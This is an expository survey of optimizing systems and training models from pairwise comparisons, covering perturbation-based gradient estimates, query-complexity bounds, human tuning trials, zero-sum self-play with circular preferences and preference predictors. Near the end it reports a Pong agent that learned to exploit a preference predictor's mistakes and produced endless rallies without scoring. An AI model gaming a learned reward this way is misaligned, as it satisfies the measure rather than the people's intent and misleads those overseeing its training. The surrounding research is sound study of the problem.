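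Random directions help with smooth raters too. With random mirrored pairs at h = 0.5, the average estimate in the worked example is (0.547, 0.137). This is a little over half as long as the comparison gradient, but the engineer needs only the ratio of its components, which is exactly 4 to 1.

When the directions are random, it makes sense to use larger perturbations than the table for separate sliders suggests. To get the gradient's direction typically within about 6°, the engineer needs about 1,200 answers with random pairs at h = 0.1, but only about 150 at h = 0.5.

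The result is exact only because v is quadratic and the viewer is equally sensitive to changes in every direction. If a large perturbation washes out the highlights, choosing directions at random won't correct the resulting error.

Chen and colleagues' symmetry condition requires every direction to be equally likely, and they note that picking an axis and a sign at random doesn't meet it. This matters when the rater is close to exact, but matters little with a smooth rater and a very small h, because the mean answers are then nearly proportional to the slopes.

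### Changing every parameter at once

The idea of perturbing all the parameters together is older than its use with comparisons. In 1992, James Spall published a method called simultaneous perturbation for systems where an instrument measures the value, possibly with noise. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, contrasts it with the classical approach, which makes two measurements for each parameter. Simultaneous perturbation makes two in total, at x + hu and x − hu, and estimates every slope from their difference.

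A single estimate of this kind is poor because it mixes the effects of all the parameters, but the errors tend to average out over many moves. Spall reports that, under fairly general conditions, the two methods are equally accurate after the same number of moves, although simultaneous perturbation uses p times fewer measurements when there are p parameters.

One application was timing the traffic lights in a road network. According to Spall, testing one light at a time would have taken years or decades, while changing them all together would take several months. Another application was locating buried objects from electrical measurements, where the calculation took about 4 minutes instead of 6 or 7 hours.

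In Spall's formula, the engineer divides the difference between the measurements by each parameter's own perturbation. A common choice is to change every parameter by the same amount, up or down at random. Dividing and multiplying then have the same effect apart from scale. But those perturbations don't cover all directions evenly. With two sliders, they lie only along the diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1). In the worked example, an exact viewer would vote for both, and the average would be (1, 0), which ignores the second slider. Using measured values avoids this error because the measured gain is larger along the first diagonal than along the second.

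### Learning from search-engine users

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, replaced the two measurements with a comparison. They wanted to improve a search engine using its visitors' clicks. Clicks are a poor absolute measure of quality because people tend to click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But if the engine merges two rankings into one list, the clicks can indicate which ranking is better.

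The Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent algorithm compares the current settings with a version perturbed in a random direction. If the perturbed version wins, the settings move a small step in that direction. If it loses, they don't change.

Ignoring the losses doesn't change the average direction. It replaces answers of +1 and −1 with 1 and 0, and since the random directions average to zero, the average result is the same vector at half the length. But it loses information, so after correcting for the length, the variance is about twice as large when the two versions are nearly equal, and the engineer needs about twice as many answers for the same precision. The advantage is that the settings only move in directions where a new version has won.

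Yue and Joachims tested the algorithm on data from a real search engine, but with simulated users. The system scored each document with a sum of 367 features, each with an adjustable weight. For each query, a simulated user compared two rankings on a 0-to-1 measure of how well the top ten results were ordered. The users followed a Bradley–Terry model in which a difference of 0.1 on this measure gave the better ranking a 73% chance of winning.

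After 10 million comparisons, the best settings scored about 0.595 on the 1,000 training queries. A ranking support vector machine, a standard method that learns from labels on individual documents, scored 0.612, so this is a good result for an algorithm that used no labels. However, the simulated users all had the same preferences and followed the response model. The test therefore shows that the arithmetic works on a large problem, but not that real visitors' clicks would be as informative.

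Yue and Joachims also compared perturbation sizes in this experiment. They used large perturbations because a tiny change in the weights often leaves a ranking unchanged. With the best step size, perturbations of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 led to final scores of 0.592, 0.593 and 0.595, and a perturbation of 3 led to 0.582. The weight vector had a length of 1, so the best perturbation was as large as the weights themselves. The steps were 100 times smaller than the perturbation, which gave the errors in single answers time to cancel.

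The system also did about equally well whether it moved after every comparison or collected 100 answers before each move. With the same total number of comparisons, the final scores were 0.596 and 0.595, respectively. The engineer therefore doesn't need an accurate gradient before each move, as long as the steps are small enough.

Small steps matter most near the best settings. *Preference-based optimization from noisy pairwise comparisons* uses a similar loop that also moves on losses, and points out that each estimate stays about the same length as the system improves, while only the average shrinks. At the viewer's favorite settings in the worked example, the viewer is equally likely to pick either side of a mirrored pair, but each answer still moves the sliders a full step. The sliders will wander around the best point unless the engineer shortens the steps or averages more answers.

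### Treating each answer as one bit

Cai, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator*, treat the problem as signal recovery. They have in mind tasks such as adjusting a robotic exoskeleton for its wearer's comfort.

The method treats each answer as a report, sometimes wrong, of whether the slope along u is positive or negative. It then finds the direction g that agrees best with the answers, meaning the one that maximizes the sum of C(x + hu, x) × (u · g). Here u · g is the sum of the products of matching entries, which is large when u and g point the same way.

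If g can be any direction, the solution is the direction of the summed votes, as in the procedure above. Cai and colleagues add a constraint that favors directions in which a few parameters account for most of the slope. If the true gradient has this form, the constraint filters out much of the noise from the parameters that hardly matter, but otherwise it can distort the estimate.

Their guarantees cover only bounded-error raters. With such a rater, there is no tradeoff in perturbation size, because the engineer can make h small enough that curvature rarely changes which version is better without making the answers noisier. With a smooth rater, an h that small could give the engineer almost no information.

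## How many judgments a usable gradient needs

The number of judgments needed to estimate a gradient depends on the number of parameters, d, and the error the engineer will accept, e. It also depends on how well the rater judges close pairs, and on whether the engineer can send out many questions at once or has to wait for each answer before choosing the next.

### Finding a direction with an exact rater

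With an exact rater, the engineer can find the gradient's direction by repeated halving. In the worked example with two sliders, the slopes are 4 and 1. Two comparisons show that raising each slider helps. The engineer then raises the first slider by a tiny amount and lowers the second by r times as much, which changes the value in proportion to 4 − r. The viewer prefers the new version at r = 2 but not at r = 8, so the first slope is between two and eight times the second. Each further comparison roughly halves this range. The viewer rejects the new version at r = 5, prefers it at r = 3.5, and rejects it at r = 4.25, so the first slope is between 3.5 and 4.25 times the second.

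Richtárik and Mahran (2026), in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle*, give a routine of this kind for any number of parameters. It finds the sign of every slope, picks one of the steepest, and measures the others against it by halving. For ten parameters, it needs 91 comparisons to get the direction to within 0.1, or about 6°, and 127 to get it to within 0.01.

In general, the number of comparisons needed is on the order of d log(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the error allowed in the gradient's direction. It grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and each extra decimal place of precision adds about the same number of comparisons. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, give a method that achieves this rate and prove that no method can do better. The rate has a lower limit because the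 answers must distinguish between all the possible directions. In ten dimensions, on the order of a billion directions differ from one another by 0.1 or more, and it takes 30 yes-or-no answers to tell a billion possibilities apart.

Checking a proposed direction can take fewer comparisons than finding one. Tao and colleagues' algorithm uses 3,516 comparisons, however many parameters there are, to tell whether a proposed direction is within e of the true one or more than 2e away. That is too many to help with ten parameters, but with a million it would be far fewer than finding the direction requires.

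Halving takes many rounds, because each question depends on the last answer. In *When Do Rankings Beat Signs?*, Pan, Xia and Chan (2026) calculate how many more versions are needed with fewer rounds when v is quadratic and its curvature can be arbitrarily large. Leaving out constants, for ten parameters and an error of 0.001, the engineer has to make about 10,000 versions if all the questions go out at once. Two rounds reduce this to about 600, five rounds to about 150, and unlimited rounds to about 70.

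### Why a smooth rater costs so much more

Halving fails with a smooth rater because it leads to pairs of almost equal value, and the rater is guessing between them. The engineer has to average many uncertain answers instead.

Chen and colleagues show that their random-direction estimate gets within e of the comparison gradient using on the order of d²/e⁴ comparisons, where d is the number of parameters. Doubling the number of parameters takes four times as many comparisons, and halving the error takes sixteen times as many. If the curvature of v also changes gradually, the estimate needs on the order of d²/e³ comparisons, so halving the error takes only eight times as many.

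These rates follow from the bias and variance of the estimate. For a perturbation of size h, d²/(2h²e²) answers are enough, and the largest safe h shrinks in proportion to e in the first case and √e in the second. The number of parameters, d, is squared because more parameters mean more slopes to estimate, and because a random direction in many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so the two versions differ less in value and the answers are closer to coin flips.

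The table gives the rates for ten parameters and an error of 0.1, with constants left out.

| Rater | What the engineer estimates | Rate | d = 10, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Direction of the gradient | d log(1/e) | 23 |
| Smooth, curvature changes gradually | Comparison gradient | d²/e³ | 100,000 |
| Smooth, curvature may change abruptly | Comparison gradient | d²/e⁴ | 1,000,000 |

The rows have different targets because an exact rater reveals only a direction, for which an error of 0.1 always means about 6°. For a smooth rater, e is the error in the whole comparison gradient, including its length. In the worked example that length is 1.03, so an error of 0.1 is about 10%. Near the best settings the length may be only 0.1, and the same error could leave the engineer with no idea of the direction. When the comparison gradient is half as long, the engineer has to halve e to keep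 the direction equally accurate, so each gradient needs more judgments as the system improves.

Chen and colleagues prove lower bounds that grow in the same way with d and e, so no method can improve on these rates, even if it knows the response curve and chooses each question based on all earlier answers. Their proof uses functions that are nearly straight close to x but level off further away. Comparing distant points gives almost no information about the slope at x, and nearby points differ so little in value that each answer is nearly random.

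But the constants matter a great deal in practice. Suppose the worked example has eight more sliders, already at their best settings and with the same curvature as the first two. With random mirrored pairs at h = 0.1, the engineer needs about 50,000 answers to get the direction typically within 6°, compared with about 1,200 for two sliders. At h = 0.5, about 3,200 answers are enough. That is far below 100,000, partly because this function has the same curvature in every direction, so large perturbations do not distort the direction.

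### One bit against a number

Chen and colleagues point out that estimating a gradient from noisy numerical values has the same rates, so the lack of numbers in comparisons does not explain why so many judgments are needed.

When answers are exact, numerical ratings again have little advantage over comparisons. In the paper that contains the halving routine, published in November 2026, Richtárik and Mahran study how many comparisons it takes to find nearly the best settings, not just one gradient. They assume that v is smooth and concave, and that the starting settings fall short of the best value by at most A/2 times the shortfall allowed at the end. With exact numerical values, the best methods need about d√A measurements when A is between 32 and d². Their comparison method achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 parameters and A = 1,000, this is about 3,200 comparisons,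 whereas the better of two earlier comparison methods needs about 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Fast methods usually take steps that depend on the gradient's length, which an exact rater can't reveal, but Richtárik and Mahran's method needs only directions. In each round it estimates the direction of improvement and searches along it for the best point. It then searches a plane through the starting point that contains this new point and the sum of all the directions so far.

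This result doesn't carry over to raters who are unsure about close pairs. With A = 100, the plane search has to find the best value to within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the problem's overall scale, a difference no viewer could see between two pictures.

Repeated votes help only if the rater is right at some fixed rate above one half. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* notes that the number of repeats grows with the inverse square of the rater's advantage over guessing. Suppose a viewer is right 90% of the time on every pair, and the engineer wants to be 95% sure of getting all 91 answers right in the ten-parameter routine. Eleven votes per question, or about 1,000 in total, are enough. If the viewer is right only 60% of the time, each question needs about 250 votes, for a total of over 20,000.

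For a smooth rater there is no such fixed rate. The viewer in the earlier picture example prefers a one-notch improvement in brightness 53.4% of the time, so a majority vote needs about 600 answers to be right 95% of the time. For half a notch it needs about 2,400, and the number quadruples each time the gap halves. Richtárik and Mahran list the best possible rate for such raters as an open problem. When averaging over random directions, the engineer does better to ask about a new direction than to repeat an old question, because a new direction reduces both the scatter from the choice of directions and the effect of the rater's errors.

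### When only a few parameters matter

SCOBO, the method of Cai and colleagues, needs fewer judgments because it uses the constraint described in the previous section, which assumes that a few parameters account for most of the slope. One measure of how many parameters matter is the square of the sum of the slopes' sizes, divided by the sum of the squared slopes. If k slopes are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. For slopes of 4 and 1, it is 25/17, or about 1.5.

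If this number is at most k, the number of comparisons needed to estimate a direction grows with k log(2d/k) instead of the number of parameters, d. For k = 10, the expression is about 53 with a thousand parameters and about 122 with a million. This greatly reduces the dependence on d, but the number of comparisons in the guarantee still grows with 1/e⁴. The experiments used simulated comparisons.

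The engineer also has to be right that few parameters matter. Tang, Rybin and Chang (2023), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback*, tested SCOBO on problems where this wasn't true and removed the sparsity constraint because it made the results worse.

### Ranking a batch

A viewer who puts five pictures in order has implicitly compared ten pairs. Tang and colleagues use this in an algorithm called ZO-RankSGD. It perturbs the current settings in several random directions, and a viewer ranks the results. For every pair in the ranking, the algorithm subtracts the worse version's perturbation from the better one's, then averages these differences to get a direction.

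The ten comparisons implied by ranking five pictures are less informative than ten separate ones because they share pictures. If the rater is exact and v is nearly linear over the perturbations, ranking m pictures gives as much information about the direction as judging 3(m − 1)/(m + 1) times as many pictures in separate pairs. For five pictures this factor is 2, so the ranking is as informative as judging ten pictures in five separate pairs. A ranking of ten pictures is as informative as about twelve separate pairs, although it implies 45 comparisons.

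Asking only for the best version is less efficient than asking for a full ranking. Picking the best of 100 implies 99 comparisons, but because they all involve the winner, they are only about as useful as ten separate pairs. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that a full ranking of ten versions worked better than the best of 100. On two test functions with 100 parameters, their algorithm did about as well as one that received the actual function values. A ranking can also set the step size. The rater compares the current version with several steps of different lengths along the estimated direction, and if the current version wins, none of the steps helped.

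Ranking may not save a person time, since sorting ten pictures by pairwise judgments takes at least 22 judgments in the worst case. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a related interface in which people compare groups of robot behaviors. In its simulations, grouping alone gave no advantage for the same number of preferences, and the benefit came from collecting more preferences in the same time. Expert users rated the interactive version as more efficient and useful than pairwise comparison, but found pairs easier to use.

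### When a ranking reveals more than its pairs

ZO-RankSGD treats all the implied comparisons alike, but curvature can distort those between different mirrored pairs. Pan and colleagues show how to use such comparisons safely. In their two-pair example, stated here in terms of value, the engineer moves the first slider up and down by the same amount, then does the same with the second. The rater ranks the four versions from best to worst:

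second up, first up, first down, second down

Looking at each pair alone, the engineer learns only that both slopes are positive, so the gradient could point anywhere in a quarter-circle, such as along (2, 1) or (1, 2).

The order across pairs rules out half of these directions. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains from the slopes, and let c₁ and c₂ be the effects of curvature, which are the same for both versions in a pair. "Second up" beats "first up", so

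g₂ + c₂ > g₁ + c₁

"Second down" loses to "first down", so

−g₂ + c₂ < −g₁ + c₁

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the curvature and shows that the second slope is larger (g₂ > g₁), which rules out (2, 1). If "second down" had beaten "first down" as well, the curvature could have explained both results, and the engineer could not have told which slope was larger.

Rankings have a proven advantage when curvature has nearly the same effect in every direction. To measure this, Pan and colleagues take the largest difference in the curvature effect between any two perturbations of size h and divide it by h times the length of the gradient. If this measure is at most a small constant times e/√d, one round of ranking finds the gradient's direction from about d + √(d/e) versions, apart from logarithmic factors. Using only the answer within each mirrored pair takes about d/e versions.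 For ten parameters and an error of 0.1, the two methods need about 20 and 100 versions, with constants left out. The total amount of curvature doesn't matter. In the worked example, the measure is zero because both sliders have the same curvature.

If the curvature can be arbitrarily large relative to the gradient, the guaranteed advantage disappears. Pan and colleagues also assume an exact ranking for these rates, and their experiments use simulated rankings. On two prediction tasks with six and nine parameters, their method got closer to the optimum than ZO-RankSGD when both were limited to 16 rounds. Without that limit, two other methods did better than their full-ranking version but took between 54 and 340 rounds. Careful use of rankings is therefore most valuable when there is time for only a few rounds.

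### Trials with people

People have tuned real systems with far fewer judgments than the bounds suggest. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), three people walked in a motorized exoskeleton, a frame that moves the wearer's legs. Each tried 20 gaits, comparing them and suggesting changes. After five trials, the program had narrowed down the step lengths the wearer liked.

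*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended this to six settings, including step length, step width and pelvic tilt. Six people without disabilities each tried 30 gaits in about an hour, making at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. Each then compared the program's final choice with four random gaits, without knowing that the test had begun. The final choice won 20 of the 24 comparisons. It won every time for four people, but only once for another. Beating random gaits is much easier than finding the best gait.

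The programs in both trials kept a statistical model of the wearer's preferences over the available gaits rather than estimating a gradient. The model assumed that similar gaits have similar values, so the program could use one answer to learn about many gaits, and old answers remained useful after the settings changed. The suggestions also helped, because a wearer who asks for longer steps directly names a direction of improvement.

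*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) reports a larger trial of personalizing AI models' output, with 960 people from Mechanical Turk split between several methods. Each person made 10 comparisons in a food task or 20 in a visual one, and the improvements seen with simulated users also appeared with real people. However, half of the participants were playing an assigned character instead of expressing their own tastes.

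The trial closest to the picture example is *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), in which people adjusted the colors of images and the summaries of texts. Participants spent less time per item, needed fewer rounds and were more satisfied when they compared pairs than when they rated one item at a time. However, one interface that showed several items at once led to settings that suited participants better than those from the pairwise interface.

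Tang and colleagues used their gradient estimate with human judgments to improve images from Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from text. They adjusted the random numbers from which the program starts each picture. In their examples, this produced better fingers and added a missing glass of orange juice. But the researchers ranked the images themselves, so this was a demonstration, not a test with independent raters.

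### Ten settings and a billion

With ten settings, a person can realistically give enough answers to estimate a rough gradient, but not an accurate one. In the ten-slider example at h = 0.5, the viewer picks the better version about 72% of the time. After 100 answers, the estimated direction is typically about 31° off, but a small step in that direction still gains about 86% as much as an equal step along the true gradient. At ten seconds per answer, 100 answers take about 17 minutes, while getting within 6° would take about nine hours. If the viewer tires before giving 100 answers, a statistical model like the ones in the exoskeleton trials is probably a better choice.

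Large language models can have billions of parameters. For a billion parameters and an error of 0.1, the rate for an exact rater gives about 2.3 billion comparisons. One person answering every ten seconds without a break would need more than 700 years to find a single direction. For a smooth rater, the more favorable rate gives 10²¹ comparisons. Model raters are cheaper than people, but not by nearly enough to make that practical.

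An engineer could still use comparisons to tune a few settings of a large model, as Tang and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion, leaving its own parameters fixed. Cai and colleagues' approach might work if only a few thousand of the billion parameters mattered, even if the engineer didn't know in advance which ones. To adjust all the parameters, developers train a preference predictor on people's comparisons of the model's outputs, then use it to calculate the gradient without asking a person about each direction.

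## Comparing a model's outputs instead of perturbing its parameters

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. An engineer can show a rater two answers from one model without perturbing any parameters. The rater says which answer is better, and the engineer adjusts the parameters to make that answer more likely. The engineer can compute the adjustment with calculus alone, because the model's probability of giving each answer is a known function of its parameters.

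### The gradient from two samples

Let p(a) be the probability that the model produces output a with its current parameters. Suppose the model competes against a frozen copy of itself. The model produces a, the copy independently produces b, and a rater compares them. The model's average score is the sum, over all possible pairs, of

p(a) × q(b) × C(a, b)

where q(b) is the copy's probability of producing b.

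Adjusting the parameters changes p(a) but not q(b) or the rater's judgment, so to get the gradient of the average score, the engineer replaces p(a) in the sum with its gradient, ∇p(a). A language model has far too many possible outputs to add up. But ∇p(a) equals p(a)∇log p(a), which turns the sum back into an average over outputs that the model actually produces. Since the copy starts out identical to the model, both outputs can come from the model itself:

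gradient = the average of C(a, b)∇log p(a), for independent samples a and b

This is the training rule in Christiano's post on optimizing with comparisons. For each pair, the program calculates ∇log p(a), the direction that increases the probability of a. It moves the model's parameters in that direction if a won and in the opposite direction if a lost.

Christiano specified that the derivative should be taken with respect to only the first argument of C, which amounts to freezing the copy. If both copies changed together, they would always be the same model, so neither could beat the other on average. The average score would then be zero for every choice of parameters, and its gradient would also be zero.

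The engineer can still learn from both outputs by using

½C(a, b)(∇log p(a) − ∇log p(b))

This has the same average, and it makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely.

### A model with two outputs

Suppose a model can produce only A, with probability 0.3, or B, with probability 0.7, and the rater always prefers A. The engineer adjusts the log-odds of A, which are log(0.3/0.7). As the log-odds increase, log p(A) changes at a rate of 0.7 and log p(B) at a rate of −0.3. In the table, two identical outputs count as a tie, with an answer of 0.

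| a and b | Probability | C(a, b) | Slope of log p(a) | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.09 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.21 | +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| B and A | 0.21 | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| B and B | 0.49 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |

The gradient is 0.21 × 0.7 + 0.21 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is also 0.3 × 0.7. Adding 0.21 to the log-odds raises the probability of A from 0.30 to about 0.35. If the engineer also differentiated the second argument, the two mixed pairs would contribute 0.21 × (−0.3) and 0.21 × (−0.7), which add up to −0.21 and cancel the gradient.

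If the log-odds depended on a billion parameters, the gradient would be 0.21 times the gradient of the log-odds. The program can calculate the log-odds gradient, so the rater's answers would still only have to determine one number, and about 180 pairs are enough to estimate it to within 10%, or about 140 with the version that uses both outputs. With perturbations, the number of judgments grows with the number of parameters. A real model has many possible outputs instead of two, so it needs more answers, but the rater never has to judge the effect of each parameter.

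The method also works with an exact rater, because the probabilities of the outputs change smoothly with the parameters even if the rater's answers do not.

However, the rater can only judge outputs that the model produces. If A had a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about 1 pair in 500 would contain both outputs, and the gradient would be about 0.001. If the model never produced A, it would never learn that the rater prefers A.

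Following the gradient raises the model's chance of winning a comparison, but it may not raise the average value of its outputs. Suppose a change makes the output 1 point better 80% of the time and 5 points worse 20% of the time. This lowers the average value by 0.2 points. But a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model, with each point of difference multiplying the odds by e, would prefer the new output about 59% of the time.

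### When preferences run in a circle

If the rater consistently prefers outputs with a higher value, training should favor the best output, which beats all the others. But when raters disagree, there may be no such output. Suppose Ada, Ben and a third viewer, Cleo, share a screen with three color settings. From best to worst, Ada ranks them warm, neutral, cool; Ben ranks them neutral, cool, warm; and Cleo ranks them cool, warm, neutral. Two of the three viewers prefer warm to neutral, two prefer neutral to cool, and two prefer cool to warm.

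Each viewer is consistent, but no set of scores can match the majority's choices, because warm would have to score higher than neutral, neutral higher than cool, and cool higher than warm. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives circular preferences as one reason not to describe people's choices with a single Bradley–Terry model.

Christiano treated comparison as a zero-sum game in which one player produces a and receives C(a, b), and the other produces b and receives −C(a, b). He argued that if training with comparisons converges, it converges to the minimax equilibrium of this game. At that equilibrium, the model chooses its outputs with probabilities that maximize its worst-case average score. Because the game is symmetric, that score is zero, so no opponent can beat the model on average.

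If one output beats all the others, the equilibrium is to produce it every time. The color settings instead beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a model plays rock half the time, paper 30% of the time and scissors 20% of the time. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock and loses to scissors, for an average score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. To give no opponent an advantage, the model must play each option a third of the time.

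*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four options, two of which tie for the most wins. A trained scoring model would have to score one of the two higher, and which one might depend on noise in the data. The equilibrium mixes three of the options equally. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies the same solution to language models under the name von Neumann winner.

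*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the game with probabilities instead of scores. Each player's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers that player's output. The two probabilities add up to 1, so this is the same game on a different scale.

### Is the equilibrium a good outcome?

Christiano defended the equilibrium by arguing that no alternative reliably outperforms any output the model might produce. Paper beats rock, for example, but rock does better than paper against scissors. More generally, every output the model uses at equilibrium does at least as well, on average, against the model's own outputs as any alternative. Christiano said this was "basically enough to make me happy with an AI's behavior". He also thought only the minimax equilibrium could be sensible when preferences come as comparisons, but added that this did not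 make it sensible.

The equilibrium prevents any alternative from winning consistently, but it can't remove the disagreement. In the example, the model would choose each color setting a third of the time, and whichever it chose, two of the three viewers would prefer another.

The equilibrium also doesn't always share outcomes fairly. If there are only two options and 51% of people prefer the same one, the equilibrium is to choose that option every time, so the other 49% never get what they want. This contradicts Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that such a solution never leaves a significant part of the population consistently unhappy.

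Christiano also accepted answers of +1 and −1, which ignore how strong a preference is. This can change the equilibrium a lot. Suppose rock beats scissors by 1 and scissors beats paper by 1, but paper beats rock by only 0.1. In equilibrium, the model plays rock and paper about 48% of the time each and scissors about 5% of the time. If the rater reports only which option won, the model plays scissors a third of the time. No option reliably outperforms another in either case, so Christiano's defense applies to both, even though the model behaves very differently.

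### Training that never settles

Christiano's claim depended on the training converging, which may not happen when preferences are circular. Suppose an engineer directly adjusts a model's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Against the current model, rock scores −0.1 on average, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2. Adding a tenth of each score to that option's probability gives 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18.

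This step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the model moves around the equilibrium instead of toward it. It comes to favor paper, then scissors, then rock again. Because each step has a finite size, the model also drifts slightly outward, and here its distance from the equilibrium grows from 0.216 to 0.219. *GARIP* (2026) describes such cycling as a classical fact about self-play with gradients. The latest version of the model never converges, although the average of all the versions does.

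Training can also stop at a strategy that loses to another. A model that always plays rock gets only ties against itself, so its gradient is zero even though paper would beat it. Christiano's claim therefore holds only if the model keeps trying all the options.

Swamy and colleagues prove a guarantee for the average of the versions. Their algorithm needs only one model, as Christiano had suggested, because the game is symmetric and two identical players would make identical updates. The model produces several outputs, a rater or a preference predictor compares each with the others, and each output's reward is its share of wins. On simulated control tasks, the algorithm learned from fewer samples than methods that train a scoring model. With circular preferences, it consistently found the equilibrium, while the scoring approach always settled on a single behavior. These experiments used artificial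 preferences, so they do not test how reliable human answers are.

The average is awkward to use in practice because averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't average their behavior. The engineer could keep the old versions and pick one at random for each output, but *GARIP* notes that developers normally keep only the last network.

Some methods make the last version converge. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, analyze an "optimistic" update, which uses the previous step to anticipate how the opponent will change. They prove that after an initial period, the distance from equilibrium shrinks at a steady percentage rate if some equilibrium gives every output a positive probability. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but it wouldn't if we added a fourth option that loses to all the others.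 Language models probably don't meet it either, because they have an enormous number of possible responses that nobody would prefer.

### Games in which each player sees only comparisons

*Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) studies a broader problem, in which each player has adjustable settings and a hidden value that depends on everyone's settings. A player can learn which of two settings is better for them while the other players' settings stay fixed, but not by how much.

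Comparisons alone provide too little information for some standard goals. Theorists often judge a learning player by regret, which is how much more the player would have earned by sticking to the best single choice in every round. That choice might have been better in some rounds and worse in others, so calculating regret requires the sizes of the gains and losses. Barakat constructs two games that produce identical comparisons, and a sequence of moves that has zero regret in one game and steadily growing regret in the other. Swamy and colleagues can still use regret because they define the payoff as the result of the comparison.

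Comparisons determine a game's pure Nash equilibria, which are combinations of settings where no player can do better by changing only their own. Barakat's algorithm searches for one by having every player run the comparison loop on their own settings, with one mirrored pair per round. The comparisons can be wrong, but only at a fixed rate that doesn't depend on how close the pair is.

Barakat proves that the players' latest settings converge to Nash equilibria if some technical conditions hold and a single function ranks each player's options the way that player does. In Christiano's game, such a function exists when the answers reflect a consistent value v, because both players then try to raise v(a) + v(b). No such function exists when preferences are circular. In rock-paper-scissors, the players can keep taking turns switching to a winning option, and the function would have to rise with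 every switch even though they eventually return to the same options. Barakat's result therefore doesn't remove Christiano's proviso for circular preferences, where it matters most.

### Training a preference predictor

The most direct way to use the gradient from two samples is to ask a person to compare every pair. Each update requires new comparisons because the model's outputs keep changing. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) considered direct feedback impractical for systems that learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience because it would require far too much human input, so they trained a preference predictor instead.

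Three processes ran at once in their system. A simulated robot or game player practiced, using the predictor's scores as its reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equally good, or that they couldn't tell. The predictor learned from all the answers so far, using a Bradley–Terry model adjusted for a 10% chance that a person answers at random. The researchers trained several predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most.

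On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers were enough to nearly match a system trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as error-free artificial ones to equally efficient. The exception was one task where human answers were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to favor a robot that was standing upright.

Seven Atari games were harder, but with 5,500 human answers the system improved substantially on most of them. It never got past the first level of Q*bert. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of system trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences are weak evidence.

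People took three to five seconds per answer, and each experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. The one-legged robot learned its backflip from 900 answers in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimate that the predictor reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of about 1,000.

They also tested whether a predictor learns better from comparisons or from scores. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though the artificial scores were exact. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the scale of the rewards, which made them hard to predict. On the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither format was consistently better. So comparisons can help the learner even when the scores contain no human error.

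A system can exploit a predictor's mistakes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the behavior changes.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that choosing the output with the highest value predicted from human comparisons can fail, however many comparisons of the same kind are collected. They assume that an output's value is a weighted sum of known features. With more data, the standard way of fitting the weights becomes accurate for the kinds of comparison in the data. But an output that people have rarely judged may have a high predicted value by luck, and the system will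 then pick it. Zhu and colleagues prove that subtracting a penalty for uncertainty solves this problem, provided that the data contain enough information about the outputs a good system would choose.

### Comparing the behavior of perturbed models

*Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) avoids using a predictor by combining random outputs with perturbed parameters. The algorithm perturbs the current model in a random direction and runs both versions many times. A panel of people then compares the runs in pairs, one from the perturbed version and one from the current version.

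For each pair of runs, the algorithm converts the panel's votes into a difference in value. For example, if 73% of the panel prefers the new behavior, the Bradley–Terry model implies it is about 1 point better on the scale used earlier. The algorithm averages these differences over all pairs, multiplies the average by d/h and the direction of the perturbation, and uses the result as a gradient estimate.

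Converting the votes before averaging them correctly handles changes that usually help but sometimes do serious harm. In the earlier example, a change won 59% of comparisons but lowered the average value by 0.2 points. A large panel would split 73% to 27% in favor of the change on the runs where it helped, and almost unanimously reject it on the runs where it made the output 5 points worse, so the average of the converted votes would be negative. But this method requires many people to vote on every pair.

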